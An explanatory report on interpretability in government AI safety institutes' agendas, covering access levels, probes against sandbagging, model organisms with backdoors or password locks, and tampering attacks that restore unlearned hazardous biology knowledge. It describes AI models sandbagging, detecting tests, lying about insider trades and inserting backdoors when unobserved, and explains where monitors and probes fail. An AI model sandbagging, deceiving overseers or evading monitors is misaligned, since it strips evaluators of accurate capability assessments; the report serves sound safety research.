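# Interpretability in the research agendas of government AI safety institutes

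## What safety institutes do and what it takes to look inside a model

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, researches the risks they pose and advises ministers on both. Britain opened the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The OECD, in its AI policy database, describes it as the model for later bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in 10 countries besides the UK.

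The UK government's founding paper for UK AISI, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving basic safety research, and sharing information among government, companies, academics and the public. UK AISI is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe. It also has no say over releases, so its mandate does not stop a company from releasing a model after an alarming test report.

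The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Its choice of methods is therefore hard to judge from outside.

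The institutes' main work is testing models before developers release them. Staff set a model tasks in areas such as hacking or biology and measure how far it gets. UK AISI had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Decoder reported in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* that the US centre had run more than 40 evaluations by May. Developers supply the centre with versions that have weaker safeguards, so that a refusal does not hide an ability.

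The institutes also do research, give advice and fund outside research. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham passed on a warning from UK AISI to MPs. The institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the means of controlling them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). CAISI and two US security agencies have published 10 voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists grants and "problem books", which set out concrete research questions for outsiders.

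Nearly all testing of closed models depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2023 that eight companies had agreed to "deepen" government access to their future models before release. Three years later, UK AISI still has no power to compel companies to provide access. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

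"Access", though, can mean very different things, such as permission to type questions into a model or permission to watch what happens inside it.

### One prompt, from question to answer

Suppose a tester types "What is 17 times 6?" Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and combines them with its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and sends new lists to the next layer. The weights stay the same whatever the question. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has about eight billion of them.

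The lists of numbers that come out of each layer are called activations. The model computes new ones for every prompt, and even a small model produces several thousand numbers per token per layer. Whatever the model has computed about 17 and 6 before it answers is in those numbers, in a format that nobody designed or can read directly.

After the last layer, the model produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores $z$ into output probabilities:

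$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For example, if "102" scores 5, "112" scores 3, "96" scores 1, and all other tokens score too low to matter, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole process for the next token.

A tester who sees only the model's answers has to estimate that 0.117 probability by repeating the question, and a hundred repeats would give an estimate to within about six percentage points either way. If the tester can also see the model's probabilities, one run is enough to get the exact figure. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for showing testers more than text.

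Many models also write out their working before they answer ("10 times 6 is 60, 7 times 6 is 42"). The model generates this written reasoning, or chain of thought, token by token in the way just described, so reading it is still reading output, not looking inside the model. The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* cautions that such reasoning can be "unfaithful", meaning that it does not reflect the process that led to the answer, and that future models may reason without readable text.

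The developer can see everything in this chain. An ordinary user of a closed model sees the answer and perhaps some version of the reasoning. An outside tester sees whatever the developer agrees to show. Developers have a reason to withhold even the probabilities, because an outsider with enough of them can work out details of the model's size and architecture. If the developer has published the model's weights, making it an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can see what the developer sees, except the training data and the history of the model's development.

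### Boxes: black, grey and white

The usual terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI as follows.

Black-box access lets a tester choose a model's inputs and study its outputs. For example, the tester might give the model 500 multiplication problems and count the mistakes.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as output probabilities or some activations. A tester with this access could check how much probability the model gave to "102" when it printed "96".

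White-box access covers the full system: weights, activations, gradients (which show how a small change in each internal number would change the output) and the ability to retrain. A white-box method reads or changes those internals, for instance by switching off one part of a layer to see whether the multiplication fails. Charnock and colleagues keep the same three grades and combine them with the information a tester receives about the model to define access levels AL1 to AL3.

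Training access, meaning permission to fine-tune a model on new examples, fits this scheme badly. A tester with training access could give the model a few dozen worked multiplications and see whether its score rises more than that little practice could explain. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box when the tester supplies only the data, and white-box when the tester also sets the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Treating training access as a separate category is clearer, because a developer can offer fine-tuning through an online interface without revealing any activations. OpenAI did so with GPT-3.5, and UK AISI's agenda mentions "privileged access to fine-tuning APIs" as one of the institute's tools.

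### What a tester would look for, and with what

Much of the institutes' interest in model internals comes from the worry that models will sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests of their capabilities. For example, a model that can multiply well might deliberately give a wrong answer on a test that decides whether its developer may release it. From the outside, that answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

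A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that a question looks like a benchmark item. UK AISI's agenda includes a scenario that combines the two problems, in which a model detects the test and underperforms because of it. Two other scenarios in the agenda don't require the model to detect the test while it is happening. In one, the model misbehaves so rarely that a small sample misses it, and in the other, it waits to misbehave until it sees evidence that the date is past the testing period.

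Researchers often use three techniques to work with activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect some property. Researchers might record activations while a model gives honest and deceptive answers, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then run it on the activations from a new "96" answer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labelled examples. It is a second network that splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, which people then try to name. An analyst might find a feature that is active mostly on text about deliberate mistakes and check whether it is also active when the model answers "96". Steering changes the activations as the model runs. For example, researchers could add a pattern associated with honesty and see whether the answer changes from "96" to "102".

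White-box control is UK AISI's term for using such tools to prevent harm from a misaligned model, by either observing or changing its internals.

To test whether any of these detectors work, researchers need models with a known fault, so they train some to have one. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology, where it covers fruit flies and lab mice. For example, a model might be fine-tuned to fail at arithmetic whenever the prompt contains a certain word. Because its makers know what the fault is, they can score anyone who tries to detect it.

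The methods differ in what they demand from a developer:

| Method | Least access it needs |
|---|---|
| Transcript reading | Black-box: outputs, plus written reasoning where the developer shows it |
| Probing | Grey-box: activations from at least one layer |
| SAE analysis | Grey-box: activations from the layer the SAE covers; training a new SAE takes activations from a very large amount of text |
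| Steering | White-box: the ability to change activations during a run, which the developer's own servers can provide |
| Fine-tuning | Training access: the ability to submit examples and query the resulting model |

The boundaries between levels of access are debatable. Casper and colleagues, for instance, place interpretability work above ordinary grey-box access. But nothing in the table requires the tester to hold a copy of the weights.

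### Looking inside without taking the weights away

Casper and colleagues call the arrangement this makes possible "de facto white-box" access. The tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters.

In the simplest arrangement, an institute sends the developer a set of prompts and the code for a probe or a steering test, and the developer's staff run it and send back the scores. In a more flexible arrangement, the developer gives testers a mock copy of the model to build their analysis on, then runs the finished analysis on the real model. Testers can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues cite nuclear inspection as a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors for on-site visits.

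Letting an institute study a model's internals without giving it the weights has drawbacks. Certain products of weights and activations could let a recipient reconstruct the parameters, so someone has to vet requests. Charnock and colleagues add that the work falls to developer staff, who may not have the time or experience for it. And when the developer runs the analysis alone, the institute has to trust that it ran the right code on the right model. A company may hesitate for these reasons, and without a legal duty it can decline. Still, the option of such access weakens the claim that an institute must possess a model's weights before it can study the model's internals.

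### Whether the inside is worth the trouble

The main argument for white-box methods is about what a finite number of questions can establish. Black-box tests can show that a failure exists, by finding an input that triggers it. They cannot show that no such input exists, because the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. A black-box tester can collect conversations in which the model did not pander to conservatives or liberals. A white-box tester can ask whether the model's activations register the user's politics at all, and if a classifier finds no trace, that is stronger evidence. (Stronger, but still not proof: the information may be there in a form the classifier cannot pick up.)

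Black-box testing also has merits, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets out. Such testing works on any model, whatever its design, and measures how the system behaves, which is what people ultimately care about. The paper calls black-box results "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, but that holds only for the inputs tried, under the conditions of the test. Evaluation awareness threatens this faithfulness, since a model that recognises the test may behave differently afterwards.

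White-box methods are still immature. Casper and colleagues, who strongly favour them, concede that tools for finding concepts inside models are imperfect and that scaling a thorough analysis to large systems remains an unsolved problem. In its agenda, UK AISI recommends that researchers compare white-box, grey-box and black-box methods, because each may do better in different situations.

Lack of access and immature methods could both explain why these institutes haven't invested more in white-box methods. UK AISI's mandate may be a third reason. Its founding paper says the institute will focus on research that others in academia or industry cannot or do not take forward. Large AI companies already run interpretability teams, so an institute could reasonably leave the field to them or pay universities to work on it.

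These explanations predict different things, and open-weight models help to tell them apart. If lack of access is holding an institute back, it should use white-box methods freely on open models but not on closed ones. If the methods themselves are the problem, its interest should fade even on open models after the early experiments. If it has chosen to leave the work to others, its grants for interpretability should grow while its own team does not.

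## Testing from outside first: 2023 to May 2025

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and funded with an initial £100 million. When the taskforce became an institute that November, the government said in its founding paper that most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them and outsiders had no way to verify the results, so the institute would run its own tests. It would test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, how it might affect society, how well its safeguards held, and whether it could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

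A tester can study all of that by giving a model tasks and reading the results. The paper also promises "foundational" research, such as analysing training data for bias and studying what happens when models train on text that other models wrote. None of these examples involves a model's internals, although the paper acknowledges that evaluations may have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk.

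### Questions, experts and attacks

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, described its testing methods in February 2024. Automated tests put large sets of questions to a model and score the answers. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare people using an AI model with people using only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, to measure how much the model helps. Agent tests give the model a multi-step goal and tools such as a web browser.

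These methods produced results quickly. The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period. Working with the company Faculty AI, they broke models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting and in a couple of hours with more sophisticated methods.

An early demonstration by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, came close to the problem of hidden deception. A model managed a portfolio at a simulated trading firm, and a simulated colleague gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it when its manager asked. The researchers could follow the model's reasoning because it wrote it in a private notepad. A model that wrote nothing down, or wrote something misleading, would have been much harder to catch this way.

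UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024 in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, agent tasks and safeguards for five language models already in public use. The institute identified the models only by colour, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) notes that outsiders could not tell whether it had tested the developers' latest versions.

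*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the tiered system of testing that the AI Safety Institute was piloting by October 2024. Automated tests come first. They take a few days, and the institute aims to check and report the results within two weeks. If the results are worrying, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as writing better prompts or examining individual successes and failures. The most serious cases get full expert red-teaming and sometimes a human uplift study, which can take several weeks. This arrangement suits an organisation that may get a model only shortly before its release.

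A month later, the AI Safety Institute reported in a review of its first year that it had evaluated 16 models. It had also published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other governments and some leading developers had started to use. The UK and US institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 from outside before its release. According to NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, they compared o1's performance in hacking, biology, and software and AI development with that of four earlier models.

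The October 2024 document also lists the access that independent testers need: a version of the model without training to refuse harmful requests, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, access to a fine-tuning interface, and regular technical discussions with the developer's staff. The institute did not include activations or weights in this published list, which makes it harder to blame companies for the lack of white-box testing in these first years. It may have expected companies to refuse, or it may have had no white-box test ready to run.

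### An early promise of explainability

In February 2024, UK AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the institute, which then had 23 technical researchers, wanted to "look beyond evaluations" (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). He also announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was joining as a research director.

Four days later the AI Safety Institute named the subjects of its new foundational research, including "AI model explainability" and "interventions on model behaviour", alongside jailbreaking and new approaches to alignment. The two quoted subjects are the closest the institute's early statements come to a promise of interpretability work, but they are only items in a list, without a team, a budget or a research question. The review of the first year, nine months later, describes benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies, international agreements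 and grants, but doesn't mention either subject.

### The research agenda of May 2025

The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, to stress security, and released its research agenda on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The agenda divides the institute's work into eleven areas. Six are kinds of risk, such as cyber misuse and human influence. Two concern measurement in general, and three concern solutions: safeguards, control and alignment. Interpretability is not one of the areas, but white-box methods appear in several of them, usually as one option among others.

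The parts about measuring capabilities continue the approach of 2023. The cyber team had built more than 80 automated evaluations, and the autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The cyber team also used "expert probing", in which cyber and AI specialists question a model at length to find out how much a skilled attacker could get from it. This method is unrelated to linear probes.

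The autonomous systems team was investigating both black-box and white-box remedies for sandbagging. The black-box remedies included monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of test awareness and detecting lies from its answers alone. The team was also interested in white-box remedies, such as linear probes for deception or truthfulness, because they might be cheaper or more effective. Probes could plausibly be cheaper because they do a small calculation on activations that the model has already computed, whereas a monitor that reads the reasoning usually needs a second language model. Probes could also still be applied if future models stopped reasoning in readable text.

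The team calls the comparison with black-box and grey-box methods "essential", so probes would have to earn their place. (UK AISI's own tests of probes against sandbagging followed later in 2025.)

The control team, which works on restricting and monitoring AI systems that may be misaligned, was more tentative. It had built ControlArena, a set of environments that imitate an AI company's code and infrastructure, to test whether a model can do damage there without being caught. Future safety measures to test in it "could include" linear probes, and activation steering to stop several models from colluding. The alignment team wanted to apply interpretability to the problem that, in reinforcement learning, a model may never try the actions its training is supposed to reward.

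The agenda is an incomplete record of the institute's work. The institute says in the introduction that the work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and objectives, and the dual-use science team, which covers biology and chemistry, gives no details. But the institute wrote the agenda partly to recruit staff and attract collaborators, so it would probably have mentioned a large interpretability programme.

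### Eliciting bad contexts

Only one task in the agenda depends mainly on interpretability. It comes from a post, *Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical model that behaves well in some context A but would behave maliciously in a related context B, and in some sense "knows" this. The task is to build a method that starts from A and produces B.

Suppose a coding agent writes clean code when its instructions mention a human reviewer, but inserts a backdoor, a hidden way into the software, if they say the reviewer is on holiday. A tester could try thousands of prompts without thinking to mention a holiday. A successful method would take the ordinary prompt and return the one about the holiday.

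This task is much less demanding than explaining what every part of a network does, which the AI Security Institute calls "full neural network decompilation". The method only has to return a piece of text. Finding that text will probably require white-box access, but anyone with black-box access can check it by giving it to the model and reading the output. Because the result can be checked, Irving and colleagues think the task may be easier than "eliciting latent knowledge", an older problem in which researchers try to get a model to report what it knows even where they cannot check the answer.

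The task matters to UK AISI because its alignment team drafts safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and looks for steps that lack evidence. The safety case it planned to publish first relies on debate, a method associated with Irving in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges the result. The team hopes to prove that the systems will be honest once training has converged.

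Training limits errors only on average. A system that answers dishonestly on one input in a million may do little harm if those inputs are scattered at random, but the low average doesn't make it safe if they are exactly the inputs on which a lie would let it escape oversight. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists this problem, which it calls "interpretability for worst-case guarantees", among the work the institute wanted to fund. A reliable way to find the dangerous inputs would address the problem directly, because researchers could then train the system on them.

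Debate training could also fail because the debaters might systematically avoid a kind of counterargument that would change who wins, and so never learn to use it. A continuation of the debate that includes this counterargument is a bad context for the debater who is currently winning, so a method that finds bad contexts could supply the missing argument. Framing the problem this way lets researchers work on debate while assuming that others will solve the search for bad contexts, and it gives interpretability researchers a definite target.

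One of Irving's co-authors sketches how a solution might work. Researchers would first search a model's activations for a pattern that makes the model misbehave when amplified. They would then run a large amount of ordinary text through the model and note which passages activate the pattern. Those passages might look nothing like the original prompt, so the researchers might instead start from that prompt and change a few words at a time to activate the pattern as strongly as possible. Separate experiments had shown that some of these steps could work, but nobody had combined them, and Irving and colleagues write that none of the approaches they mention work yet.

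It is also hard to define a solution precisely. Finding one bad context proves that the model can misbehave, but finding none is weak evidence that it cannot, unless the method has a good record of finding such contexts where they exist. Researchers would have to establish that record on model organisms with known triggers. A commenter on the post objected that enough optimisation can make a language model produce almost anything, citing an estimate that controlling the numbers that represent a single token is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Such an input should not count as a solution, because it would be a jailbreak and would reveal little about what the model might do without one.

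Irving and colleagues had seen this problem and believed a sensible definition could exclude jailbreaks, but they didn't have one. Another commenter suggested accepting only inputs that read like plausible text. A further objection was that a model may have no stored list of occasions for misbehaving and may have to decide by reasoning each time. If so, researchers who search its activations for such a list may find nothing.

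This search lacked a method and even an agreed definition of success. Closed weights cannot explain the lack of progress, because anyone could attempt the search on an open-weight model.

### Tampering with models

UK AISI had produced more work on changing models' internals than on interpreting them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an attacker modifies a model's activations or weights instead of its prompt. Two of the 15 authors worked at UK AISI, and the agenda lists the study under the institute's work on safeguards.

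Che and colleagues started from a known limit of black-box tests, which is that someone else may always find a prompt that elicits worse behavior. Engineers face a similar problem with buildings, which they design to bear several times the expected load. The study was meant to find out whether tampering could serve as a comparable overload test for AI models. It was also meant to measure the threat from tampering itself, since anyone can tamper with an open-weight model.

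The researchers worked with versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Their main experiment used unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case biology that could help someone do harm. They applied eight unlearning methods, saved eight snapshots during the training of each, and added one model that other researchers had released, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The tampering methods disturbed activations as the model ran, removed weights, or fine-tuned the model.

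A good unlearning method should remove the dangerous knowledge and leave everything else intact. The team combined the two requirements in one score. For an original model $M$ and its unlearned version $M'$,

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M') = \frac{[S_{\text{bio}}(M) - S_{\text{bio}}(M')] - [S_{\text{utility}}(M) - S_{\text{utility}}(M')]}{S_{\text{bio}}(M) - S_{\text{bio}}(\text{random})}$$

where $S_{\text{bio}}$ is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and $S_{\text{utility}}$ is a weighted average of three general tests. A perfect method scores 1. The best one, representation rerouting, cut biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, when guessing would give about 0.25, and lowered general performance by only about 0.01. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

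Judged by prompting alone, this looks like a near-complete success. The most effective prompt attack raised biology accuracy by two percentage points. The most effective tampering attack raised it by 40, almost to where it had been before unlearning. Results for four of the eight methods, with the original model for comparison, show how much the type of attack mattered:

| Unlearning method | Biology accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
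|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Most of the methods had evidently hidden the knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring it and could do so in 16 training steps. Tamper Attack Resistance seemed to be an exception, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

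Most attackers can only prompt closed models, but fine-tuning can help testers predict how well those prompts will work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. UK AISI then ran a harder test, using its own prompt attacks, which its staff had kept secret from the other authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65 models, although the statistical relationship between the two kinds of attack was weaker. Fine-tuning a model therefore gives testers an estimate of its worst behaviour that usually errs on the side of caution, even for prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

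It is uncertain how far this result generalises. All the models descend from one small model, and the 65 are mostly successive snapshots from eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent tests. For this reason, Che and colleagues do not treat their p-values as formal significance tests. They repeated the experiment on nine models, most of which had extra training to refuse harmful requests. Tampering worked on these too, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks. The estimate can also be too cautious, because fine-tuning may recover knowledge that no prompt would. A developer of a closed model could fairly object to a bad report on that basis.

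That objection does not apply to open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them as easily as testers can. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined tampering attacks, defences and scoring methods in one toolkit. It cites an estimate that the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones.

None of these attacks requires understanding what a model's activations mean. The most effective ones need only training access and work without seeing the activations. UK AISI asked for this access in October 2024 and had it for some closed models by May 2025.

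## The UK's first tests of probes against sandbagging: 2025

By July 2025, UK AISI's White Box Control team was testing linear probes, which the May agenda had listed as one option against sandbagging. That month the team published results from four investigations. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Cooney ask readers to treat these results like a colleague's lab notes because the experiments were small and unfinished.

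The team started with sandbagging because developers rely on capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that fails these tests on purpose could be released with too few safeguards. The AI Security Institute adds that misleadingly low scores would make it harder to agree on how serious the risks are.

The argument for examining a model's internals is mostly that its written reasoning may be unfaithful, or that future models may not write out their reasoning. The institute cites research suggesting that unfaithfulness gets worse as models get larger. A deliberate mistake can look like an honest one even to someone who has read all of the model's reasoning. If the two differ, the difference is in what the model computed before it answered.

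Developers can already use weaker models to check stronger ones, scan AI-written code for backdoors, or limit the information each copy of a model receives. The team did not expect white-box methods to replace these methods. Bloom and Cooney suggest layering the two kinds, so that one catches what the other misses.

### How the probe works

The team borrowed its probe from Apollo Research, the organisation behind the insider-trading demonstration. None of the data used to train it involves sandbagging.

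Researchers first write short chats in which the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They also write the model's reply, a simple factual statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the honest and dishonest chats contain the same reply, and the researchers ignore its last five tokens. The probe may therefore receive activations only from "The blue whale is the", before the reply has said anything true or false. Any consistent difference between the activations from the honest and dishonest chats must come from the instruction.

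The researchers record the activations for each token at one layer (the 14th in Llama-3.1-8B). Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that is high in the dishonest chats and low in the honest ones. For a token with activations $h$, the probe's score is

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $w$ holds the probe's own weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a token had only two activations, 2 and 1, with probe weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the score 0.67. A real probe does the same with several thousand numbers.

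This gives one score per token, but a tester needs one score per transcript, so the team tried both the mean and the maximum. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.9. Over thousands of tokens, a brief lie can have little effect on the mean, while one odd word can cause a false alarm if the maximum is used.

The last step is to choose a threshold above which a transcript counts as suspicious. The team ran the probe on ordinary chats from Alpaca, a public dataset, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of them. This method needs no examples of sandbagging, which a tester would not have for a new model, but it assumes that the probe's scores on everyday chats resemble its scores when a model honestly attempts a hard test.

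Small choices in setting the threshold can change the results substantially. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated Apollo Research's original experiment and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole transcripts. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive transcripts that the probe caught in one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

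### Easy questions for a small model

The first experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the team was surprised by how subtly such a small model could sandbag. The team adapted a prompt from Anthropic that gets a model to imitate a much weaker one. The model answered mostly multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, cybersecurity and hazardous knowledge. The team counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model got the question wrong with this prompt and right without it.

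Researchers tested the probe alongside a black-box monitor, a language model (at first GPT-4o, later Claude Haiku) instructed to look for sandbagging in what the tested model wrote. The probe performed very well. The monitor performed poorly, especially on tasks where the tested model scored lower even when it wasn't sandbagging. Researchers who read the transcripts also seldom saw obvious signs of sandbagging.

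This is partly because the monitor seemed to work by identifying wrong answers and treating them as deliberate failures, which requires it to identify the right answer. Testers care most about tasks that earlier models could not do, so an older, trusted monitor would often miss the mistakes. A monitor as capable as the model under test might catch them, but it might also be misaligned and let them pass. A probe avoids this problem because it does not need the right answers.

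Bloom and Cooney conclude only tentatively that deliberate failure is easy to detect, because they studied one model, which was told to fail on simple tasks. They also say the result is no reason to avoid reading current models' written reasoning. Without an instruction, a model would have to work out when to fail and by how much, and then do so consistently. Testers often run a task several times and keep the best score, so a single good attempt could reveal what the model can do. Current models would probably have to do some of this planning in writing, where a monitor could catch it.

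### A hacking exercise for a larger model

Next, the team tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on InterCode CTF, 78 hacking puzzles in which the model uses a command line and Python to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt did not make this model sandbag reliably on tasks with written reasoning. The team therefore wrote a blunter prompt, in which the model's core goal is to hide its abilities and it must do every task very badly. Accuracy fell from 46% (about 36 puzzles) to 26% (about 20). Only 17 transcripts met the team's definition of sandbagging.

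Some of these were blatant, as when the model submitted "Fake flag" as its answer. More often it did part of the puzzle, wrote an arbitrary string into a file called flag.txt, and later read that file and submitted its contents. Honest attempts could look just as odd, because a model that cannot find the flag may guess.

The team compared the detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen sandbagging transcript higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For example, if three sandbagging transcripts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve possible pairs. The sandbagging transcript scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. A detector that guesses at random would get about 50%.

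On the hacking puzzles, the black-box monitor reached 74%. The probe reached 97% when the team took the mean over tokens and 99% when it took the maximum. Using the maximum and the 1% threshold, the probe caught 88% of the sandbagging transcripts and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones.

These figures are good, but they are based on very little data. The 88% is 15 of 17 transcripts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 97%. The 2% probably represents only one or two transcripts. Bloom and Cooney call their use of the threshold method "relatively unprincipled" and warn that the results are sensitive to it.

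Most of the false alarms made sense on inspection. Probe scores rose when an honest model that had failed many times wrote code it had reason to think would not work. In another run, the model described a file as "incorrectly redacted", and the score rose each time it mentioned the file again. The probe evidently responded to something being wrong as well as to deceit. Long agent transcripts contain many such moments, so neither the mean nor the maximum score is a reliable summary. Bloom and Cooney call this the "aggregation problem". One remedy they were investigating was to ask the model afterwards whether it had underperformed or been dishonest, and to run the probe on its short answer.

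Problems also appeared when the team gave the larger model simple multiple-choice questions, on which Anthropic's prompt did work. The probe's AUROC was 100%, but the honest and sandbagging scores were much closer together than in the smaller model. All the scores had also shifted, so the probe's natural dividing line (where $w \cdot h + b = 0$) no longer separated the two groups.

AUROC cannot show this kind of shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every honest transcript scored between 0.90 and 0.94 and every sandbagging one between 0.95 and 0.99, the AUROC would be perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every transcript. A tester could move the threshold using labelled examples of both kinds, but no such examples exist for a new model that may be sandbagging.

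### What an alarm would be worth

Even if the rates of 88% and 2% held up, their practical value would depend on how common sandbagging is. Suppose an institute runs the probe on 10,000 transcripts and, purely for illustration, 1% of them contain sandbagging. The probe would catch 88 of the 100 sandbagging transcripts. It would also flag 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

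$$\frac{88}{88 + 198} \approx 0.31$$

More than two in three alarms would be false. If only 0.1% of transcripts contained sandbagging, about 4% of the alarms would be right, compared with 83% if 10% of transcripts did.

A detector like this could still save staff work, since they would have to read 286 transcripts instead of 10,000. But a single alarm would be weak grounds for accusing a model or its developer of sandbagging.

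An institute could learn more by counting alarms over a whole test. At the same rates, a model that sandbagged on each of 100 tasks would set off about 88 alarms, and an honest model about two. Bloom and Cooney were still studying whether counting alarms helps in this way. It does if false alarms occur at random. But the threshold could be wrong for a particular model, as the shift between the two Llama models suggests. That model might then set off false alarms on most of its transcripts, and counting them would strengthen the false impression that it was sandbagging.

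### Models trained to fail

In the experiments described so far, the conversation included an instruction to fail. A model that sandbagged on its own would have no such instruction. To get closer to that case, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B into four model organisms.

Two of the four models were backdoored, so they failed only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The other two were password-locked, so they failed unless the prompt contained a password. The team trained one model in each pair on transcripts of Llama sandbagging when told to, with the instruction removed, and trained the other to copy the honest answers of a much weaker model, Llama-3.2-1B. The team then trained a new probe for each model.

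| | Learned from instructed sandbagging | Learned from a weaker model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | The probe worked well | Worse; written reasoning in the data lowered performance |
| Password-locked | Worse than on the backdoored version | Worse; written reasoning in the data raised performance |

The team had expected the weaker model's answers to cause difficulty. A model that sandbags on instruction sometimes reaches the right answer, writes "Oh wait", and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Practising this may strengthen whatever pattern of activations the probe detects. The weaker model's wrong answers are ordinary mistakes, so a model that copies them doesn't practise abandoning a right answer.

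Password-locking may cause a different problem, because a locked model fails by default and so may already be in its sandbagging state during the ordinary chats used to set the threshold. But the lock lowered the probe's performance only for the model that had learned from instructed sandbagging. The team had made no prediction about written reasoning and did not know how to interpret its opposite effects.

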